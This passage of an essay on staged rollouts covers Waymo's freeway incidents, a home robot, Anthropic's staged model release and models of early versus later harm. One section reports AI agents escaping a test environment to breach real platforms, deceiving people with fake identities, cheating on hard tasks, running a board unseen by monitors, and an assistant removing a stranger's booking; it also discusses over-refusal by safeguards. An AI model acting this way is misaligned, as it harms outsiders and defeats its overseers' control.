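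Waymo used the time to practise. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* explains that the company prepared for freeways on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads, and varied each scenario by changing how its own car and others behaved. It also worked with the California Highway Patrol to develop procedures for freeway driving.

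Waymo's record on city streets is very good. Over more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, the company reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a reduction of 82 percent, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95 percent, which implies about three instead of 58.

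An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only one of the four cities where Waymo's cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers.

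None of this settled whether the cars were ready for freeways. The institute's data end before the public freeway service began, and an earlier edition of Waymo's comparison used human crash rates for surface streets. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped (Quartz, 2026). On a freeway at night, a road crew can close a lane that was open when Waymo mapped it.

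Closures like these caused the trouble. The table covers the first year of Waymo's freeway service. The events up to June come mostly from Waymo's own account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) covers the return of public rides, and the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) covers the events of November.

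| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Waymo starts to offer freeway rides to the public. |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving while it makes changes. |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
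| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall the software of 3,871 vehicles. |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume with new software. |
| 29 July | Freeway rides start to return for the public, first in Phoenix. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on Route 101. |
| 6 November | A car tries to get past highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways. |

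Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else, but its cars kept driving on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of the company's 13 operating areas where it had offered freeway rides.

Part of the plan worked. Waymo pulled its cars back a day after the incidents in May, and the company says the construction zone encounters in November caused no collisions or injuries. But the evidence for letting the cars return was weak. They came back with software meant to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow down when one seemed likely. A little over four months later, cars drove into another closure. In a statement to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) stressed that the new incidents came after earlier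 restrictions and corrective actions.

Waymo said in the recall report that its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and also put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. A car could therefore be so cautious about one danger that it drove into another. An engineer who tests each safety rule separately might never see this fault, because it lies in how the software ranks the rules.

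Seven teenage drivers would probably not all have driven between the same cones, as the seven cars did on 18 May. Every car runs the same software, so the incident looks more like one error repeated than seven separate errors.

Counting crashes would have missed the problem. Rules that the California DMV (2025) proposed would require companies, for some kinds of automated driving, to report their test miles in the conditions they were applying for and their collisions in the previous 12 months. A car that drove at speed past a road crew without hitting anyone would add nothing to that collision count. The DMV evidently considered more than collisions when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles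 and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and it has set no date for doing so.

The bar also still allows Waymo to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, as Potter reports, so the company keeps collecting the experience it lacks. The DMV has returned the cars to an earlier stage, with a different supervisor. The DMV can restrict a company further if it has to. Waymo's former competitor Cruise lost both its permit to carry the public and its permit to test without a human operator, according to the California State Assembly.

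Waymo's history only partly supports the argument about later risk. Years on city streets left the cars unprepared for closed freeway lanes, as the argument predicts, but a company that had started on freeways in 2018 would have met the same lanes with worse software. The history better supports supervising a system in its first months in a new setting as closely as if it were new, because success in one setting is weak evidence that the system can handle hazards that are rare there.

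Regulators can also widen a permit faster than a company uses it. In November 2025, the month freeway rides began, the DMV opened the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California to Waymo. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) notes that the company had not announced when it would start serving the new areas. Waiting is sensible, because a company that adds new places and a new type of road at once has a harder time working out which of them caused a problem.

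California has since given local emergency officials a way to shrink the permitted area within minutes. According to Sierra Daily News, they can declare a small, temporary zone that driverless cars may not enter, and cars already inside have to leave. The exclusion covers all driverless cars, so a fire chief can use it without knowing how the software works.

### A household robot with a remote supervisor

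Household robots are at a much earlier stage. 1X sells NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid robot weighing 30 kilograms, for $20,000 or for $499 a month with a six-month commitment (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). According to The Robot Report, NEO is expected from the first day to open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights at night.

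When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, its owner books a session in which a 1X employee supervises the robot remotely. 1X calls this expert mode and presents it as a way to get the laundry done while the robot learns. Owners can also mark areas of the home that NEO must never enter and have it blur people's faces. Visitors who haven't agreed to be seen may welcome the blurring, because the employee needs to see the room to supervise the robot.

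NEO's rollout therefore has limits and a supervisor. The other two parts are harder to find. 1X promises that the robot will gain abilities with each software update, but that promise doesn't include a standard the robot must meet first.

Some of NEO's limits are probably software too. The company lists a top hand speed of 8 metres per second, nearly 13 times the 0.63 metres per second that ISO's limits would allow the 10-kilogram arm in the chest example. That figure doesn't make NEO dangerous, because it has padding and low-inertia drives and nobody expects it to move at full speed beside a person. But if software keeps its hands slow near people, an update could loosen that limit in every home at once.

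1X has left the hardest users for later. Abdullahi reports in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* that the company eventually aims to help elderly parents and people with disabilities, but admits it is still refining these uses. The care home had the same problem. If the first buyers are mostly healthy, the robot will learn a lot about kitchens but very little about people who can't step out of its way. The remote employees may not make up for that, since the expert who tried to lift a mannequin by remote control kept dropping it.

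NEO goes through another stage before it reaches its first customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that in 2026, 1X was sending the robots from its new Californian factory to its own laboratory and to a company-run programme of home tests. Heise's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries. A home test has an advantage over a sale because the people in the home know it is a test and the company hears about every accident, however minor.

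The next step could be very large, because the factory's target is 10,000 robots in its first year. If each robot does something dangerous once in ten years, 10,000 of them will produce nearly three such events a day. Robots in a hundred homes would produce about one every five weeks, enough to learn from and few enough to investigate individually.

### From restricted to public in about two months

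Anthropic lifted a limit much faster than Waymo did. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a language model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations, including partners in a security programme named Project Glasswing. Two months later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Waymo took seven years to get from its permit to its first public freeway rides, and this difference in speed is evidence for the third premise.

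Fable 5, the model Anthropic released to the public, still has safeguards that keep ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking about sensitive biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains. When a request triggers them, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of people who defend computer systems and run infrastructure. Restricted access therefore continued alongside the public release. Anthropic now grants permissions based on what users need and how far it trusts them, whereas permissions under a graduated licence depend mostly on age and time.

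A weaker answer is usually better than a refusal, and the user sees a message explaining that the other model is responding. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 with this fallback scored only four points more than Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability, which gives an idea of the general loss. The loss could be much greater for a security analyst, since the Mythos models first stood out for their hacking ability.

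Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95 percent of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so at most one session in 20 involved the weaker model. It also admitted that its safeguards would block some harmless requests at first, but the 95 percent figure doesn't measure how many. If 50 sessions in 1,000 involve the weaker model and one user in 1,000 means harm, then at least 49 of those 50 users mean no harm. Some of them may still have asked for something that Anthropic would rather not give to strangers, so the safeguards were not necessarily wrong in all 49 cases.

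To estimate how many requests were wrongly blocked, someone would have to read and judge a sample of them. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from these models for 30 days to better manage malicious activity, and says it won't train new models on that data. Reviewers could also use these records to find wrongly blocked users, though keeping them is a drawback for customers who would prefer that nobody kept their data at all.

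The restricted stage probably taught Anthropic little about over-refusal, a problem also found in other models. The early users were security specialists and other selected organisations. Anthropic could learn from their requests what the model was able to do, but not how often a student's homework or a nurse's question about an infection looks like an attack. The second stage was the first real chance to measure that. Anthropic told Fortune that it wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could and was improving the safeguards after launch, which suggests that it expected to learn about ordinary users only once they were using the model.

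A hosted model is much easier to restrict after release than a household robot. Anthropic can tighten Fable 5's safeguards for everyone within hours, without recalling any hardware, but it can't take back an answer that somebody has already used.

### When early use harms outsiders

A limit can also fail before anybody decides to lift it. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) reports that in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and used exposed credentials and security flaws to break into four platforms and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The breaches caused disruption and data theft. They happened during an internal test, the stage that should be safest for people outside the company.

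Other tests went wrong in similar ways. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes one by Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI. The models were supposed to attack a fictional company, but they had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails to real people.

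The developers learned from these incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* summarises the detailed reports that the two companies published in September. The companies attributed much of the problem to small operational mistakes that let the agents go online, and to tasks so hard or impossible that the agents resorted to cheating. Developers can fix both causes by checking the network connection before each test and giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done.

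But a plan to return a system to an earlier stage after a bad result is of little use if the developer doesn't notice the result. OpenAI's agents also spent two months on a German wiki, where they ran their own message board. Two independent researchers found the activity by searching the open web. None of the company's monitoring had caught it, according to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*.

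The people affected by an incident may be the last to learn of it. Insurance Business reports that OpenAI disclosed the wiki case only when it was about to become public. People who run a website can't close a security gap they haven't heard of, or look for other intruders who may have used it.

An AI agent can harm outsiders in everyday use. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. It had the man's permission to use his account but no permission from the stranger. The same behaviour would be much more serious on a hospital's waiting list.

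All these cases differ from a trial in a care home, where the people at risk can at least be asked for consent. The road crew on Route 101 also had no say in whether Waymo's cars were ready. Because outsiders can't be asked for consent, a rollout plan has to protect them in other ways. It can treat harm to them as a reason to return the system to an earlier stage, and it can require the developer to notify them quickly. OpenAI was working on a framework for reporting such incidents when Fortune (2026) covered the wiki case in September, though some safety researchers doubted that a voluntary framework would be enough.

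Supervision may also get harder from one stage to the next. Fortune reports that OpenAI was then rolling out a new model, Astra, whose written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's had. A staged rollout relies on supervisors seeing at least as much at each stage as at the one before. If they can see less of what a new model is doing, its clean record may only mean that they missed something, and the developer should narrow its permissions until they can see as much as before.

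## Weighing harm now against harm later

The fourth premise of the argument about later risk is that an exclusion adds more harm later than it avoids now. The eldercare pilots measured neither amount for a robot that lifts people, but a short calculation shows what the premise depends on.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the maker of the care home's laundry robot is also developing a robot that lifts people. It could try out lifting now on consenting residents, with a carer beside each one, or keep its robots a metre away until the finished product goes on sale. The early trial prevents more injuries than it causes if

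N₁ × p₁ < q × N₂ × p₂ × L

The left side is the number of lifts in the trial (N₁) times their injury rate (p₁). On the right, N₂ and p₂ are the number of later lifts and their injury rate, q is the chance that somebody later removes the limit, and L is the share of later injuries that the early experience would prevent.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A trial of 2,000 supervised lifts, with one injury per 1,000, would cause 2 injuries. A million later lifts, with one injury per 10,000, would cause 100. If L is 0.2, the trial would prevent 20 of those 100, provided the later lifts happen. The trial is therefore worth its harm if the maker puts q, the chance that its robots will one day lift residents, above 2/20, or 0.1.

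Suppose the maker could learn nine tenths of what the trial would teach by using mannequins. Only the remaining tenth counts as a benefit of the trial, so L falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the trial prevents 2 injuries instead of 20. The break-even q rises to 1, so even if the maker is certain to sell lifting robots, the trial only breaks even. Tests with good mannequins can therefore defeat the fourth premise even if they don't provide everything the trial would teach.

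L is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and 0.2 may be too high. Suppose a single fault, such as a hand that catches on the resident's shoulder, would cause a fifth of the later injuries, or one injury in every 50,000 lifts. Even if the fault injures people ten times as often in the trial, there is only about a one in three chance that it will cause even one injury in 2,000 lifts. The maker is likely to find the fault during the trial only if it also records near misses and complaints.

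Lessons from an early robot must also apply to the later one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, argues that not every early deployment teaches a company something of strategic value, because the lessons may be tied to a design that doesn't last. A pilot is worth more if the company builds it around reusable tests. For a lifting robot, one such test might be a standard measure of how hard its hand drags on skin, which would still be useful after the maker replaced the hand.

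### Wide use also teaches

The main objection to this calculation is that it credits the trial with lessons the maker would have learned anyway. If the finished robot's hand catches on people's shoulders, customers will complain and the maker will fix it. The trial prevents only the injuries that would have happened before that fix. The table keeps the invented numbers and changes only how soon the maker would learn the lesson without a trial.

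| When the maker would learn the lesson anyway | Later injuries the trial prevents | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20 | 0.1 |
| After 500,000 later lifts | 10 | 0.2 |
| After 100,000 later lifts | 2 | 1 |
| After 20,000 later lifts | 0.4 | The trial never pays |

How quickly the maker would learn depends on how fast it sells robots. A thousand robots that each lift ten people a day reach 100,000 lifts in ten days. The maker is unlikely to notice a pattern in the complaints, find the cause and send out a fix in that time, so the trial would be worthwhile. Twenty robots would take 500 days, which is long enough to fix most faults. A slow launch therefore provides much of the benefit of an early trial, and a maker that plans one has less reason to experiment on residents now.

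The objection also assumes that homes report injuries and that somebody connects a bruise in one home with a bruise in another. Otherwise the maker may not learn from these injuries even after a million lifts.

### What waiting for better driverless cars would cost

The calculation leaves out the injuries that happen while the robot is delayed, when carers go on lifting residents and sometimes drop them. Suppose, again with an invented number, that carers injure a resident in one lift out of 2,000. The trial's 2,000 lifts cause two injuries but replace lifts that would have caused one, so the trial adds one injury overall. The finished robot, at one injury per 10,000 lifts, would prevent 400 injuries over a million lifts. Delaying a robot that is safer than the carers could easily cause more injuries than the trial would.

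Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, at the research organisation RAND, made this kind of comparison for driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model, which compares future road deaths with and without the cars. The model's user chooses how safe the cars are at launch, how fast they improve, how quickly people adopt them, and how the amount and safety of ordinary driving change. Two of the scenarios show how many more people could die on United States roads because of waiting.

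| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars cover 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, Kalra and Groves used 500 scenarios to compare releasing autonomous vehicles when they are 10 percent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all the conditions they tried over about 15 years, and in all of them over about 30 years.

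These results depend on the user's assumptions. According to RAND's documentation, the model calculates deaths from the user's hypotheses about how fast the cars will spread and improve, and doesn't predict either. One important assumption is that miles on the road make the cars safer, but Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows that a company can drive tens of millions of miles without learning about a rare hazard.

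The model supports the fourth premise less than it appears to. Cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers reduce deaths from the day they go on sale, so nobody has to accept more deaths now to have fewer later. Learning may also explain little of the gain. In the early scenario, the cars are about 90 percent safer than today's drivers by 2035, only five years before the nearly perfect cars go on sale in the late scenario. Most of the extra lives saved probably come from replacing human drivers 20 years sooner.

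RAND's earlier commentary *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considered a harder case, in which regulators allow cars that are not quite as safe as human drivers. It suggested that this might still save more lives overall if early use improved the cars quickly. This is the trade-off in the fourth premise, and it is much less certain than the one in the 2017 scenarios because the extra deaths come first and the improvement may not follow.

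Both RAND publications warn about public reaction. Kalra said that a backlash against a crash, even one caused by a relatively safe car, could halt the industry and might lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". Groves suggested in Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that the technology might end up "on ice for 20 years".

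A 20-year freeze would last about as long as the delay in the late scenario. Even if an early crash were certain to cause one, early release might do little worse than waiting, provided that the public later accepted the cars as readily as it would have without the crash. But the crash might make people less willing to accept them. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) reports that highly publicised deaths, such as that of a pedestrian during an Uber test in Arizona in 2018, greatly affect public trust and can slow or stall adoption. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) reports that only 13 percent of US drivers in a recent survey would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and 61 percent would be afraid. No crash has yet frozen the whole industry, and California gave Waymo its first permit for driverless testing in the same year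 as the Uber crash.

A similar setback could happen with care robots. If a badly supervised trial ended with a broken hip, homes might refuse lifting robots for years, including much better ones. The maker would have to count both the injury and that delay among the trial's harms.

### How a guaranteed floor slows learning

A maker can let a system experiment while guaranteeing that overall results never fall far below those of the usual method. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) worked out how much payoff a learner gives up to meet such a guarantee. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know. It has to try several options to find the best one, and it loses something whenever it tries a bad one.

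The learner has a default option with a known average reward, μ₀. At every step, its total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the default alone would have earned. If α is 0.1, for example, its total can never be more than 10 percent below the default's. It can risk whatever it has earned above that minimum on trying other options.

Suppose the care home scores every lift from 0 to 1 for comfort. The usual hoist averages 0.5, and the home sets α at 0.1, so the floor is 0.45 per lift. Each lift with the hoist adds 0.05 to the budget. As far as the learner knows, a new method might score 0, so trying it once could use up 0.45. The learner therefore needs nine lifts with the hoist before it can try the new method. If the home tolerates a loss of only 1 percent, each hoist lift adds 0.005 and a trial could use up 0.495, so the learner needs 99 hoist lifts first.

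As the learner collects results, its worst-case estimate for a good method rises, and trying that method again uses less of the budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm returns to the default only when another experiment might push the total below the floor. They proved that the floor reduces total reward by at most an amount proportional to K/(αμ₀), where K is the number of new options, ignoring a factor that grows very slowly with time. Halving the tolerated loss doubles this limit. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, so some slowing is unavoidable.

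The slowing can be temporary, however. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the default gave an average reward of 0.5, one alternative gave 0.6 and three gave 0.4. With α at 0.1, the cautious learner eventually did nearly as well as one without a floor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) covers problems in which the options share features, so that trying one also teaches the learner about others. In these problems, the learner falls back on the default only a limited number of times, so the total loss from caution stops growing. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the idea to chains of decisions and proves that the time spent on the safe default grows more slowly than the total time.

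A blanket exclusion corresponds to setting α to zero. Ordinary lifts then add nothing to the budget, so the learner can never try a method that might be worse than the hoist. Even a small tolerance makes learning possible, which is a good reason to replace some exclusions with strict limits.

A floor on average results is the wrong protection against injury, because after hundreds of comfortable lifts a robot could break a resident's hip and still meet the floor. The home could use the floor for comfort and speed, where a bad result is soon over, and set a separate cap on force that applies no matter how well earlier lifts went.

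### Harm that nobody can undo

The break-even calculation assumes the maker can stop when it discovers a problem. Gans (2024) shows how much this assumption matters in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, society chooses how widely to use a technology in each of two periods. The technology brings a benefit but may also do damage that exceeds it. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the damage before the second.

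Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, that any damage amounts to 4 per period, and that both periods count equally. These numbers are also invented. If people cannot learn from use, full use is worthwhile only when the chance of damage is below 25 percent. If they can learn from the first period and withdraw the technology before the second, the limit rises to 40 percent, because they risk only one period of damage.

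If nobody can withdraw the technology, full use from the start is best only when the chance of damage is below about 14 percent. At a 20 percent chance, society does best by starting with two thirds of full use and expanding only if no damage appears. If people can withdraw the technology, society should start with full use at that same 20 percent chance.

How people learn about the risks also matters. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about them over time, whether or not anybody uses the technology, and their model favours gradual adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning" and agrees that it removes the reason to hurry. He adds that laboratory results carry over less well when the effects depend on how people behave, as when a robot frightens a resident.

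Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. In their model, a company can't reverse its expansion, may know more than the regulator, and may gain more from success or suffer less from failure than society does. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly if it wants. With slower expansion, if evidence of harm arrives tomorrow, a hundred robots are in use instead of ten thousand. The theorem doesn't determine the cap for a particular robot, which depends on how likely and how serious the harm is.

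### When counting injuries is not enough

The break-even calculation fails for catastrophic harms, but for reasons other than severity alone. If every injury were a thousand times worse, both sides of the inequality would grow a thousandfold and the trial would look just as good.

Nobody can measure p₁ for very rare events. A one in a million chance of killing a million people amounts to an average of one death per trial. A developer would need about three million trials without a disaster to show with reasonable confidence that the chance is no higher than that. L is doubtful too, because it depends on enough people and institutions surviving the early harm to use the lesson. A developer can't improve its design and run a second trial after helping somebody start a pandemic, as it could after a robot hand bruised somebody's shoulder.

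The calculation also adds up injuries regardless of who suffers them. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the engineer Koopman objects to judging driverless cars this way. He imagines that they cut US road deaths from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children hit on marked crossings by cars that ran a red light. In another example, wealthy passengers face no risk while the risk to pedestrians triples. Total deaths fall in both cases, but the children and pedestrians could reasonably object.

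Koopman would therefore require the cars to meet several conditions at once, even if they were safer on average. One is that they don't substantially increase risk for any identifiable group of road users. A similar condition for the care home would stop the maker from using the benefit to a larger number of future residents to justify testing on residents who can't refuse.

Developers have little reason to impose such conditions on themselves. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that bears little or none of the harm its product does to people who don't use it, and that is more optimistic about this harm than society is. The developer tests on more people than society would choose, and sometimes releases a product that society would withdraw. Fining it for the damage doesn't fully solve the problem, because an optimistic developer expects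 to pay too little. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator decide whether the product needs a limited test, then use the results to permit release or require withdrawal. They note that this works only if withdrawal ends the harm.

Finally, identical robots can fail together. Suppose 1,000 robots each lift ten people a day, and a faulty update makes them injure someone in one of every hundred lifts. They injure 100 people on the first day, as many as were expected over a million lifts in the earlier example. An early trial could not have revealed the fault, because the update didn't exist yet. Koopman makes the same point about cars, whose past record may be a poor guide to their safety after a software change. The maker could send each update to ten robots first, which would cut injuries on the first day to about one. That won't help if the fault appears only on a certain date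 or when a shared service goes down.

### The case for permanent exclusions

These failures are reasons to make some exclusions permanent. If a limit will stay in place, q is zero and so is the right side of the inequality, which means no early harm is worth accepting for practice. Instructions for making a biological weapon are the clearest case. Most users never need them, and a general-purpose assistant that must never provide them has little need to practice providing them. Experiments with data filtering also suggest that a model kept ignorant of such material can remain so through a good deal of retraining.

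The same can be true of a few physical acts. A care robot never needs to press on a resident's throat, so its maker can forbid that in every model. But a permanent ban on all touch would rule out robots that lift residents.

But a developer can't make q zero by itself. Its managers may change, its successor may need the forbidden ability, and a rival may never have accepted the ban. If each of ten developers independently has a 10 percent chance of dropping the ban, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one will. To keep an ability out of the world, a ban has to cover successors and rivals, which usually takes an enforceable law or agreement.

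This reply is a strong objection to a company relying on its own ban to keep everyone safe, but it doesn't show that the company should drop the ban. The ban still prevents whatever harm the company's own systems would have done, and the company's early experiments would make a rival's product safer only if the rival learned from them. If the danger comes from rivals, the company may do more good by publishing its safety tests, or by helping hospitals and software companies prepare, than by giving its own system the same dangerous ability.

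A limit is also more likely to last if the people in charge of it have a continuing reason to keep it. Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that, in a version of their model with a finite number of technology levels, the adjustable cap is the only policy that has their worst-case guarantee and that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. A fixed ban can lose its justification as evidence comes in, and the people in charge may then lift it all at once.

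### Does restraint store up a jump in capability?

Some critics expect restraint to let unused capability build up, as well as keep people from gaining experience. This argument is best known from debates about pausing AI development. Suppose governments banned more capable AI systems for five years while computer chips kept improving. If the computing power available for a given sum doubled every two years, developers could buy nearly six times as much when the ban ended. They might then catch up quickly, leaving society less time to adjust to each new system. People in the field call this unused potential an overhang. Narayanan, a computer scientist, makes the related argument, in slides published by the World Bank, that trying to keep dangerous technology out of people's hands makes the shocks more sudden when they come.

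AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for this pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. To count, a case needed a steady trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then fast growth driven by inputs that had kept improving.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once somebody put one in a record car, speeds rose very quickly for about two years, but they didn't quite return to the old trend and soon stalled again. Few people spent much money on such cars, so the delay may have been longer than it would be for an important technology.

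Fibre-optic cables showed an even clearer pause and recovery, but progress paused because the next generation needed three technical improvements at once. Alcohol was a better test of a ban, since the United States prohibited it from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that production costs fell suddenly when the ban ended, although AI Impacts found no reliable cost data.

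AI Impacts concludes that overhang is uncommon and suggests several reasons. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different sources. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than they were before it. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a banned field, and its suppliers lose customers, so the field's inputs may improve more slowly.

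This is reasonable evidence that a jump is not the normal result of a ban. But it is weaker than it first appears, because very few of the technologies in those several hundred graphs had a long pause imposed from outside and then fully lifted. AI may also differ from most of them. A reader who replied to AI Impacts argued that a ban stops progress in many fields because it stops the research they depend on, whereas progress in AI may depend on computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a ban.

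The history of bans also affects how q should be estimated. If governments seldom lift their bans completely, the third premise is less likely to hold for a ban written into law, and early exposure is harder to justify. q may be much higher for a limit that a developer sets itself, since Anthropic opened a class of model to the public two months after restricting it to selected organisations.

A jump in capability could affect care robots too. Makers of factory robots have good reason to build stronger motors while care homes wait to let robots lift residents. The first robot allowed to do so could therefore be strong enough both to hold an adult and to crush her ribs. Its maker could introduce the new strength gradually by using a torque cap like that of Held and colleagues and raising it as evidence from supervised lifts comes in.
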